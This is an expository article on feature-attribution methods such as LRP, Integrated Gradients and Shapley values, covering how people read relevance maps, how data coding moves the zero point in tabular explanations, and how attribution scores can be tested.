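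A high score on a sink may be correct, since deleting the marker would shift the attention it receives to other tokens and could change the output considerably. But the score doesn't identify any content the output was based on, so many displays could reasonably leave the marker out.

Leaving attribution out of a display creates another problem if the software then rescales the remaining scores. Using Nguyen's averages, removing all template tokens would raise the question's share from 25% to 39%. Removing the model's own earlier words as well would raise it to 71%, although the question contributed no more than before. A display can avoid this by showing how much attribution it has left out.

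### Why this word and not that one

Yin and Neubig narrow the question by asking why a model chose one token instead of another. For "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Gradient times input usually highlights the last word, here "from", which makes a verb ending in "-ing" likely but would fit "crying" or "walking" just as well. With their method, the map highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying", and "stop", which suggests something unwelcome, when the alternative is "walking".

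A contrastive explanation attributes the difference between the two tokens' logits. Suppose "from" contributes 5 to the logit of "barking" and 5 to that of "crying", while "dog" contributes 3 and 1. The contrastive scores are 0 for "from" and 2 for "dog". This also removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities. The subtracted term in the formula above is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

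log p(barking) − log p(crying) = z(barking) − z(crying)

To check the maps, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Here "teenagers" determines the right form, so it should score highly. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally matched these determining words better than ordinary maps, which didn't always do better than random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the determining word and the prediction, which fits the observation that ordinary maps favour the last word.

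They also tested whether the maps help people predict a model's behaviour. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability. Each student saw 40 sentences for each of 10 word pairs, for a total of 4,000 guesses.

| Highlights shown | Correct guesses | Highlights rated useful |
|---|---|---|
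| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive leave-one-out | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive highlights significantly improved students' guesses, but the gain over ordinary highlights was only about 1.5 percentage points. With leave-one-out scores, the share of highlights that students found useful rose by 18 points, far more than their accuracy did. The highlights did little to help students foresee GPT-2's mistakes. When the model had ranked the wrong word higher, students guessed correctly 48% of the time without highlights and 52% with contrastive ones, both close to chance.

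A contrastive map also requires someone to choose the alternative. A model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens allows as many contrasts, each with its own map. Yin and Neubig reduced this number by grouping alternatives with similar maps. When the model predicted "he", for example, one group consisted of female pronouns, so a single map could be used to examine why the model chose a male pronoun. But contrast doesn't resolve interactions between words. If we ask why the model chose "positive" over "negative" for "not bad", we still have to divide the +3 between "not" and "bad".

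### How people read the colours

Readers can misread the map even when the scores are correct and the question is clear. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, using colours that didn't come from any model. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words coloured at random intensities. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Since the colour directly represented importance, nothing else should have affected the 7,500 ratings.

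Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but other properties also had an effect. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. The same colour got lower ratings in longer sentences, and ratings rose gradually over the course of the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones. Participants seem to have mixed the importance shown to them with their own view of what should matter in a review. One participant gave a red full stop a middling 3 because it was unclear why it would be important.

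Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, and sentence length in two. Sentiment affected the ratings only in the first study, although the German study did not test it.

The last study also compared coloured words with bar charts, which give every word the same amount of space. The bars removed the effect of word length but not most of the other effects. Correcting the colours in advance removed the upward drift over time but introduced a different distortion related to word length. Readers also compared words within a sentence instead of judging each colour on a fixed scale, so colours that are comparable across sentences may not lead to comparable judgements.

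Jacovi and colleagues studied how neighbouring words affect how important a highlighted word seems. They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw Shapley values from a real model. In the random condition, a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because readers treat the two as a unit. When the neighbour was unrelated, a word seemed less important next to a brighter one. Neighbours also affected the ratings of the real scores, but within phrases the effect came from the word on the right instead of the left. Some of the effects were only just statistically significant. The evidence that neighbours matter is therefore stronger than the evidence about which neighbour matters and in what direction.

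Readers may also draw conclusions that the scores don't support. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that four participants took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as advice on which way to change the feature. Someone who reads text scores the same way could see a score of −0.5 on "bad" in "not bad" and expect deleting the word to raise the output, but deleting it lowers the output.

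Ratings of importance don't show whether maps help people make decisions. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 participants a model's answers to questions about short texts. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw maps made with Integrated Gradients or a conservative version of LRP. Others saw highlights made by people, written explanations, or no explanation. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine-made maps, but performance did not differ significantly between the groups. The group that saw Integrated Gradients maps scored highest, although it rated them lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust.

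Across all participants, those who trusted the model more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to perform worse. This is partly because the study was designed so that half the answers were wrong, which meant distrust helped. The correlation could be weaker with a more accurate model. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a map by whether it marks the words they would have marked, and warn of an "explanation confirmation bias". A map that highlights a plausible passage can then make a wrong answer more convincing.

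The same risk affects explanations in ordinary sentences, the main alternative to heatmaps. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared the two for a classifier that detects fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise such reviews and used the answers to guide a language model that wrote the explanations. In a study with 166 participants, these explanations did better than LRP word highlights on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

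Those measures record how people perceived the explanations, not whether they understood the classifier. Naveed and colleagues point out that real and fake reviews often use similar words, so highlights tend to show statistical patterns that mean little to readers. They consider this a weakness of word highlights for ordinary users, but it may be the most important thing for someone checking the classifier to know. If the model relies on meaningless patterns, an accurate map should look meaningless, while a fluent explanation that cites the cues people expect could hide the problem.

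## What does a score on a table column tell the reader?

In a table, each row usually describes one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column holds one property, such as income. The meaning of a column's score depends on how someone coded the column, because the epsilon rule counts every contribution from zero and the coding determines what zero means. The score still looks easier to interpret than a word's, because the column has a name and a fixed meaning. Such scores have a practical use for lenders, since two US laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require them to give reasons when they refuse credit, as Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*.

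### Moving the zero

Suppose a credit model adds 0.02 points for every thousand of income. An applicant with an income of 50 thousand gets 0.02 · 50 = 1.0 points, and the epsilon rule gives income a relevance of 1.0. Developers often standardise a column before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 20, this applicant's income becomes 0. A model with a weight of 0.4 and a bias of 1.0 then computes the same function, but income gets a relevance of 0 and the bias gets the 1.0.

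Another common coding maps the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1. The last column below assumes that incomes range from 10 to 210.

| Income in thousands | Relevance, original values | Relevance, standardised | Relevance, scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Relevance of the bias | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The three models agree on the output for each applicant, but for the applicant with an income of 30, income counts in favour under two codings and against under the third. If a lender gave the most negative scores as the reasons for a refusal, whether a low income could be among them would depend on the coding. The difference between two applicants' income scores is more stable, and for incomes of 90 and 30 it is 1.2 points under every coding.

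Changing a column's units without moving its zero does not affect its score under the epsilon rule. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies the input by 1,000 and divides the weight by 1,000, so their product stays the same. Under the w²-rule, which uses squared weights, the same change would reduce income's share relative to the other columns by a factor of a million.

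Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used images of handwritten digits to show how moving the zero point changes attributions. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had the same weights, gradients and predictions, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. But LRP, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different maps for the two networks. The brightest parts of the digit now had the value 0, so gradient times input no longer gave them any relevance.

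Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest value in the data, because that value shifted with the data. This baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image, because the baseline stayed uniform. Recoding the data leaves the map unchanged only if the baseline goes through the same transformation.

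In another experiment, Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift that made the outline of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. A reader would notice the cat, but they doubt that people would catch a similar manipulation in language or audio. Tables don't allow this visual check either, because their columns have no spatial arrangement and a distorted explanation is just a different list of numbers. If a developer stores income as the difference from 50, the first applicant's income gets a score of 0, which doesn't look wrong.

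### Categories and blank cells

A network cannot multiply a category such as "employed" by a weight, so developers often use one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it doesn't. The epsilon rule gives the zeros no relevance, so an unemployed applicant gets no negative score in the "employed" column, even if the model adds points for employment.

Many developers leave out the column for one category, called the reference category, because zeros in all the other columns already identify it. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points for employed applicants and 0.2 for self-employed ones, and subtracts 0.6 for unemployed ones. The relevance of employment then depends on which category the developer leaves out.

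| Coding of employment | Employed | Self-employed | Unemployed | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column per category | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| "Employed" as reference | 0 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| "Unemployed" as reference | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

With "unemployed" as the reference category, an unemployed applicant gets no relevance for employment, although the model's output is the same as under the other codings. Keeping a column for every category doesn't remove the ambiguity. Exactly one column is 1 for each applicant, so adding 0.3 to all three weights and subtracting 0.3 from the bias leaves every output unchanged but raises every applicant's employment score by 0.3. The explanation therefore depends partly on how training happens to divide the total between the weights and the bias.

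Blank cells cause similar trouble, because most networks need a number in every cell. If developers fill blanks with the column's mean and then standardise, a missing income becomes 0 and gets no relevance, just as an average income does. Some developers add a column that flags missing values. If the flag is 1 for a missing income and the model subtracts 0.5 for it, the flag gets a score of −0.5. If the flag is 1 for a known income, the model can add 0.5 for it and lower the bias by 0.5. An applicant who left the field blank then gets the same output, but the flag's score is 0.

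### Columns that carry the same information

If a table contains both the income an applicant stated and the income an employer confirmed, and the two are always equal, a model could give the columns weights of 0.02 and 0, or 0.01 and 0.01, or 0.05 and −0.03. The predictions would be identical for every row in the data, but for an income of 50, the epsilon rule would give scores of 1.0 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5, or 2.5 and −1.5.

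Each pair of scores correctly describes its model. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the −1.5 that a higher confirmed income makes borrowers less likely to repay. Testing the scores by removing a column doesn't help much, because setting one income to 0 and leaving the other at 50 creates an applicant unlike any in the data.

One remedy is to remove overlapping columns before training. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hunt and Turner removed columns from the data for a model of monsoon storms until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. The remaining scores are easier to interpret, but a column's score may also reflect information in the removed columns. Higgs and colleagues add that such pruning becomes difficult with very many columns.

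### LRP on customers, card payments and loans

Ullah, Rios and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data Using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, applied LRP to two public tables. One described 7,043 telecom customers, 27% of whom had left the company, and one-hot coding turned its 19 columns into 28. The other contained about 285,000 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The team trained convolutional networks on both, although these networks detect patterns among neighbouring inputs and the order of columns in a table is largely arbitrary.

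One study compared LRP with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around a single case. On the telecom table, five of LRP's eight highest-ranked columns also ranked high with the other two methods, including a monthly contract, fibre-optic internet and monthly charges. LRP took 1–2 seconds per record on a laptop, LIME 22 seconds and SHAP 108 seconds. The agreement is some evidence that these columns mattered to the network, since the three methods work differently. It is weaker evidence for the exact scores, because SHAP replaced absent values with the column's average while LRP measured contributions from a baseline of zero.

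The coding makes one of the paper's interpretations doubtful. Ullah and colleagues say the model predicted that a customer would leave partly because the customer had no phone service, since the phone-service column had a high score. But if the column used 0 for "no", the epsilon rule could not have given it any relevance. Either the customer did have phone service, or the coding or propagation rule was different. Ullah and colleagues judged the heatmap by whether it fitted what is known about telecom customers, and it seemed plausible that a customer without phone service would leave.

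Even that kind of judgement was impossible for the card payments. To protect privacy, 28 of the 30 columns hold principal components, which are mixtures of the original columns with names such as V14. A reader who sees a high score on V14 can't tell which property of the payment looked suspicious.

To validate the telecom scores, Ullah and colleagues retrained models on the 16 highest-ranked columns. The best network's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.5%, and its F1 score from 0.66 to 0.73. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they ranked the columns using test records that the first network had classified correctly, which means the selection used the test labels. They also varied the network's architecture. Simpler models hardly changed, with logistic regression staying at about 80% accuracy and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, at about 76%. They did not compare these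 columns with 16 chosen at random or by another method. Many columns in this table also overlap. Internet service takes up three of them (DSL, fibre and none), and any two determine the third, so a model can lose several columns without losing information.

*DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar propagation method and lists independence from a baseline as an advantage. Its rule divides relevance among a neuron's positive terms, its negative terms and the bias, and gives an input of 0 no relevance. Zero therefore serves as a baseline here too, although the user doesn't choose it. As printed, the formula for the default mode also makes negative contributions positive. For the neuron 2x₁ − x₂ at (3, 4), it gives 6 and 4 instead of 6 and −4. On a loan application, this would hide which columns counted against the applicant, though a second mode separates supporting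 from opposing relevance.

The DLBacktrace paper tests its method on 1,024 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, using a four-layer network with 89% accuracy. On a robustness measure, DLBacktrace scored 0.56, SHAP 0.68 and LIME 0.93, and the paper treats lower values as better. But it describes the measure as how much an input can change before the explanation changes significantly, which would make higher values better, so the result is hard to interpret. On complexity, where lower is also better, SHAP did best with 1.23, against 2.20 for DLBacktrace and 2.57 for LIME. Neither measure tests whether an explanation's scores are correct, and a method that gave every applicant the same scores would be perfectly robust.

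### A system with known equations

Nobody knows the true formula for which customers leave or which borrowers repay, so Higgs and colleagues used a system whose equations are known. The Lorenz-63 system describes a simplified form of convection with three equations. It is chaotic, so small differences between starting states can grow quickly. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead from three input columns, x, y and z, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

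In the original coordinates, the system doesn't visit the all-zero state in its long-run motion. Higgs and colleagues standardised the inputs, which made the mean state the zero point. They point out that the mean state may not be possible either.

They compared seven methods with references calculated from the equations. Each type of score had a reference with the same formula, but with the real system's derivatives in place of the network's. For gradient times input, for example, the reference was the system's derivative times input. The sizes of the scores correlated strongly with the reference for their own type (0.86–0.99, leaving out one LRP rule) and weakly with the others (0.19–0.33). So a gradient score and an LRP score can both be accurate even when they are largest for different columns.

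The exception was the α1β0 rule, which passes on only positive contributions. LRP with the epsilon rule in every layer had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. Using α1β0 in just one layer reduced the correlation to 0.68. Higgs and colleagues consider such rules less suitable when a model predicts quantities, because opposing influences are then often as important as supporting ones.

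The network's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether its attribution scores matched the references. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the system responds to changes in different directions. Where the response was more uneven, six of the seven methods came closer to their references (correlations with attribution error ranged from −0.46 to −0.80), but the network's forecasts were slightly worse (the correlation with forecast error was 0.23). The scores matched least in the stable regions, where forecasting was easiest.

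A mismatch can occur even when the attribution method correctly describes the network, because a network may forecast well without having learned the real dynamics. Similarly, a credit model's accurate predictions wouldn't show that its attribution scores reflect what makes borrowers repay. The references also can't show which type of score to use, since each is based on the definition it is meant to check.

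### Transformers that treat columns as tokens

Transformers for tables usually turn each column into a token. FT-Transformer, for instance, multiplies a numeric value by one learned vector and adds another. Standardising codes an average income as 0, so its token is just the added vector, which can still receive relevance. If software reports one score per token, an average income can therefore get a high score. That score is measured from a token of zeros instead of a column value of 0, and a token of zeros usually doesn't correspond to any income.

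FT-Transformer's designers measured each column's importance by averaging attention weights over all rows, layers and heads. According to *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025), they found that this worked about as well as Integrated Gradients on a few real tables. The average leaves out what each token contributes through its value vector, a limit that attention weights also have in language models. Because it is taken over all rows, it also can't explain a decision about one applicant.

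### Relevance that falls on other rows

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN make predictions for tables they were not trained on. TabPFN learns from many synthetic tables. To use it on a new table, one supplies labelled rows as context with the row to be predicted, and the model's parameters don't change. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that interpretability work on tabular models has mostly measured the importance of columns, which doesn't reveal how the model arrives at a prediction. In models like TabPFN, relevance can also go to the columns and labels of the context rows.

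Suppose the context contains two past borrowers, one with an income of 48 who repaid (label 1) and one with an income of 20 who didn't (label 0). A new applicant earns 50. If attention gives the first borrower a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the model averages their labels with these weights, it predicts a 0.9 probability of repayment. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed, so it assigns all the relevance to the first borrower's label and none to the applicant's income. Yet if the applicant earned 22, the second borrower would probably get most of the attention, and the prediction would be much lower.

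Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make this averaging explicit. They replace a foundation model's final layer with a function that weights each training row by its similarity to the new row, so every prediction is a weighted average of training labels. On 55 datasets, their models performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models. They use the perplexity of the weights, which is roughly the effective number of rows, to measure how many rows a reader would have to inspect. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the perplexity is about 2.8.

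The weights are exact for the final layer, but like attention weights on tokens, they don't equal the effect of removing a row. If those three rows have labels of 1, 0 and 1, the second contributes 0, yet removing it and rescaling the other weights raises the prediction from 0.7 to 1. With labels coded as −1 and 1, the same row would contribute −0.3. The position of zero therefore matters for labels as well as columns.

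*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for context rows with leave-one-out effects, the changes in the model's prediction error when each row is removed, on 38 datasets with up to 4,096 context rows. For Integrated Gradients, the path ran from padding, which stands for an absent row, to the real row. On the model TabDPT, the average rank correlation between Integrated Gradients scores and leave-one-out effects was 0.20, and it varied widely between datasets. Approximate Shapley values for rows reached 0.91.

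They also changed the labels of 20% of the rows and tested whether the scores could identify those rows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Integrated Gradients scored 0.60 and leave-one-out scored 0.90. Padding may be a poor substitute for removing a row, because Integrated Gradients runs the model on rows that are partly real and partly padding, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

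The paper's own method, TICDA, fits a linear model to the vectors the foundation model computes for each row. It then estimates how a row's weight in that linear model affects the error, assuming that the other rows' vectors stay the same. In contexts of 4,096 rows, removing a row changed the vectors by only about 0.5%. TICDA ran in under three seconds and reached a correlation of 0.79 on TabDPT and 0.67 on another model, TabICLv2.

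The 0.67 correlation is for a row's influence on the prediction of its own label, which is useful for finding mislabelled rows. When Benihaddadene and colleagues measured influence on other rows instead, the correlation on TabICLv2 fell to 0.33. Someone asking which past borrowers determined the prediction for a new applicant needs this second kind of influence.

The evidence is stronger for using the scores to choose which rows to remove from the context. Removing the half of the rows that scored lowest with TabICLv2 raised the balanced accuracy of a different model, TabPFN-3, from 59.0% to 64.4%, whereas removing a random half lowered it to 56.6%. This shows that TICDA can find groups of harmful rows, but it doesn't test TICDA's explanations of individual predictions.

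### Declaring the baseline

Shapley-value methods make the comparison explicit because the user has to state what replaces an absent column. In the credit model, an income of 50 gets a score of 0 if the baseline is the average applicant, but −0.4 if it is the average approved applicant, who might earn 70. The second baseline seems more useful for explaining a refusal, but nothing in the model determines which one to use.

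Higgs and colleagues describe an example from climate science, in which Mamalakis and colleagues explained a network that estimates average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the scores showed why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and the tropics and subtropics stood out. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the scores showed why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land and mid-latitude oceans stood out.

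If the baseline is a complete row coded the same way as the data, it also solves the problem that zero stands for a different value under each coding. An income of 50 compared with a baseline of 70 gets a score of −0.4 whether the input is in thousands, standardised or scaled from 0 to 1.

The user still has to decide how to treat related columns. Marginal Shapley values replace an absent column without regard to the remaining columns, while conditional Shapley values replace it with values that are likely given those columns. Suppose a table lists stated and confirmed income, which are always equal, and the model uses only stated income, with a weight of 0.02. For an applicant with an income of 90, when the average is 50, the output is 0.8 above average. Marginal Shapley values attribute all 0.8 to stated income, while conditional Shapley values attribute 0.4 to each column.

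| Shapley values for an income of 90 | Stated income | Confirmed income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The marginal values correctly show that the model does not use confirmed income. But calculating them can mean running the model on impossible applicants, such as one with a stated income of 90 and a confirmed income of 20, and a more complex model may behave unpredictably there. The conditional values avoid such applicants but give half the score to a column the model never uses. That could mislead a developer who wants to know what the model computes, though it could help an auditor who wants to know whether the model's output reflects a protected characteristic through some other column. Conditional values also require an estimate of how the columns depend on one another, and Higgs and colleagues warn that Earth science data rarely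 support such estimates well.

Computing time limits both versions. Exact Shapley values for 28 columns involve about 268 million subsets, so software has to approximate them. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to produce Shapley values along with its predictions. This makes explanations fast, but the developer probably decides during training what an absent column means, before anyone asks for an explanation.

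Scoring related columns as a group removes some of these choices. The two incomes together get 0.8 under both versions. Grouping also helps with categories once the user specifies a baseline. Compared with an employed applicant, an unemployed one gets −1.1 for employment under all three codings above. With one column per category, that total is the sum of −0.5 for not being employed and −0.6 for being unemployed. If the baseline were a self-employed applicant instead, the total would be −0.8.

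## How can a relevance map be tested?

In the loan example, an unemployed applicant's employment score depended on how employment was coded, and each score followed correctly from its definition. So to test scores, we have to compare them with something outside the definition, such as the effect of changing the input, an answer known in advance, or the map of a deliberately damaged network. These comparisons measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

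The easiest check is to add up the scores, which helps to find programming errors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* suggests setting all of a model's biases to zero, so that the LRP scores of the input tokens should sum exactly to the explained logit. This works for CP-LRP but not for AttnLRP, whose softmax rule absorbs relevance even without biases. But shuffling a map's scores among the tokens leaves the total unchanged, so a useless map can pass. Nguyen likewise found on OLMoE that the gap between the total and its target was a poor guide to the quality of a ranking.

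### Removing one input or many

Leave-one-out effects measure how the output changes when one input is removed, but they miss redundancy. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both words, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a leave-one-out effect of 0, the same as "the". Shapley values give the two words 0.5 each, which would count as an error in a comparison with leave-one-out effects.

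You and colleagues use leave-one-out as a benchmark because it depends only on the function a network computes. It is the right benchmark for measuring the effect of removing one word. For other purposes, a relevance map may correlate poorly with it only because the text contains the same evidence twice. Removing words in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs.

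A deletion test keeps removing words, so it can detect this redundancy. If a map ranks "superb" and "excellent" first, the output falls to 0 after two deletions. A ranking by leave-one-out effects can't separate the two words from "the", so the drop may come much later. This may be why leave-one-out had a smaller deletion gap than either LRP variant on BERT.

The drawback of deleting words is that a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input looks strange, whether or not the deleted words mattered. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) describes a remedy called ROAR, which retrains the model from scratch on the reduced inputs. In the original ROAR experiments, Integrated Gradients did worse than a random order, and so did guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on a network's later layers.

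Retraining also changes what the test measures. If a table contains the same income twice and the model uses only the first copy, a retrained model can switch to the second. Its accuracy stays the same, so the first copy wrongly appears not to have mattered to the original model. ROAR is therefore better at identifying inputs with information that nothing else supplies than at identifying the inputs a given model used.

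### Three replacements on DNA

The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces a deleted input. Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, tried three replacements. DNABERT-2 is a transformer that processes DNA as tokens made of the letters A, C, G and T. The team trained it to recognise human promoters, which are regions near a gene where the cell starts reading it, and fruit-fly enhancers, which regulate that reading. Its accuracy was 94% on promoters and 78% on enhancers.

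They explained DNABERT-2 with AttnLRP, splitting relevance equally in its gated layers. For comparison, they applied ordinary LRP to convolutional networks with accuracies of 85% and 77%. They then replaced the highest-scoring 1% to 50% of each sequence with an "unknown" symbol, random letters, or complementary letters (swapping A with T and C with G).

When unknown symbols or complements replaced parts of the sequence, DNABERT-2's output generally changed more than that of the convolutional networks. With random letters, the convolutional networks' output changed slightly more once half the sequence had been replaced. Kurth and colleagues advise caution about random letters because these can recreate a meaningful pattern by chance. Complements are also limited as a test because they leave the combined share of G and C unchanged, so a model that relied on this share would hardly react.

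These results are moderate evidence that AttnLRP finds letters that affect DNABERT-2's output. They don't show that AttnLRP does this better than LRP does on the other networks, because a larger change could also mean that DNABERT-2 is more sensitive to damage. Comparing two attribution methods on the same network would avoid this problem.

The deletion test also leaves out much of the relevance, because Kurth and colleagues removed the tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence from the maps. These tokens received by far the highest scores, and their share of the relevance grew with sequence length. Kurth and colleagues then rescaled the remaining scores to run from −1 to 1. The test can therefore support the order of the remaining tokens, but not the size of their scores.

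To compare the two kinds of network letter by letter, the team had to convert token scores into letter scores. If a five-letter token has a score of 10, each letter can get 2, which conserves the total, or the full 10, which raises the total to 50. The two networks' maps agreed better when each letter got the full score. Agreement was moderate for promoters and close to zero for many enhancers. The level of agreement is weak evidence either way, since two accurate networks may rely on different patterns.

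Kurth and colleagues used software that groups high-scoring stretches of DNA into recurring patterns and compares them with JASPAR, a database of known DNA motifs. They conclude that AttnLRP's maps correspond to known biological patterns. A match supports the map, but a pattern missing from the database could be a discovery or an error. The comparison can't distinguish the two, which matters because finding new patterns is a main reason for explaining such models. *Position* (2026) argues that research on genomic models relies too heavily on anecdotes to judge interpretability methods.

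Researchers can also use a deletion test to tune a method. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares LRP with other methods by masking genes, then uses the same evaluation to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model. This is a sensible way to choose rules, but the winning combination's score will tend to be too high unless it is measured again on new data. LRP also has more settings to tune than gradient times input, so tuning can raise its score more.

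### Tests with a known answer

If we know in advance which words should matter, we can check a map without changing the input. In *A Close Look*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used grammar to determine those words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys". The researchers collected about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia that had at least one misleading noun, such as "cabinet", between subject and verb. A parser identified the subject of each sentence, and the subject's tokens served as the correct answer.

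The team tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which chose the right verb form in 92–97% of sentences. GPT-2 and Llama were given only the text before the verb, and BERT the whole sentence with the verb masked. For each correct choice, the researchers attributed the difference between the logits of the two verb forms to the input tokens. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

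| Subject among the top two tokens (%) | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
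| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP did best on Llama and ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2, both by wide margins. BERT's scores were lower, probably because its inputs were longer, averaging about 30 tokens compared with 11 for the other models. The researchers say they can't yet explain why the ranking of methods differs between model families even though most of the components are similar.

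Llama's gated feed-forward layers are one possible cause, because AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral may also come partly from such layers. But they can't explain why AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on BERT and loses to it on GPT-2, since neither model has them. The position of the normalisation layers and the reading direction don't explain the pattern either, since GPT-2 resembles Llama in both. The cause may be a combination of features, or something the models learned in training.

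Which method does best also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit most often ranked the subject near the top, but CP-LRP placed a larger share of its positive relevance on the subject (37% against 34%). This share never exceeded 41% in any case, so a method can often rank the subject near the top while placing most of its positive relevance elsewhere.

Mistakes in the answer key can have an even larger effect. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, though that subject may belong to a different verb. It scored each relevance map by the reciprocal of the subject's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit averaged about 0.60 with the original key and 0.81 with the corrected one. This difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit (0.81) and AttnLRP (0.63) on the same model.

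Even a correct answer key describes English grammar, which may differ from what the model uses. In "these keys to the cabinet", a model can get the number from "these". An accurate map would then highlight "these", and the test would count it as a mistake. The misleading nouns make it likely that the models use the subject in most sentences, so the large gaps in the table are good evidence. Small gaps could come from sentences like this one. The Lorenz-63 study has a similar limit, because it couldn't guarantee that the network had learned the known equations.

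### Scrambling the later layers

A relevance map should change if the computation behind the network's output changes. To test this, one replaces the parameters of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on, and compares each new map with the original. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in 2018. Sixt and colleagues applied it to LRP and similar methods on image networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images.

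The z⁺-rule fails this test because it passes on only positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and the z⁺-rule sends 60% of each neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with relevances of (1, 0) and one of "dog" with (0, 1). After three layers, these become (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). The two explanations are now nearly the same, so the layers above have little effect on the final relevance map.

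Negative contributions prevent the explanations from becoming alike. If each neuron instead sends 2 times its relevance to the neuron directly below and −1 times to the other neuron in that layer, the total is still conserved. After three layers, the explanations are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), so they remain different. But the scores are 13 or 14 times the size of the output, which illustrates why rules that keep negative contributions often produce noisy maps.

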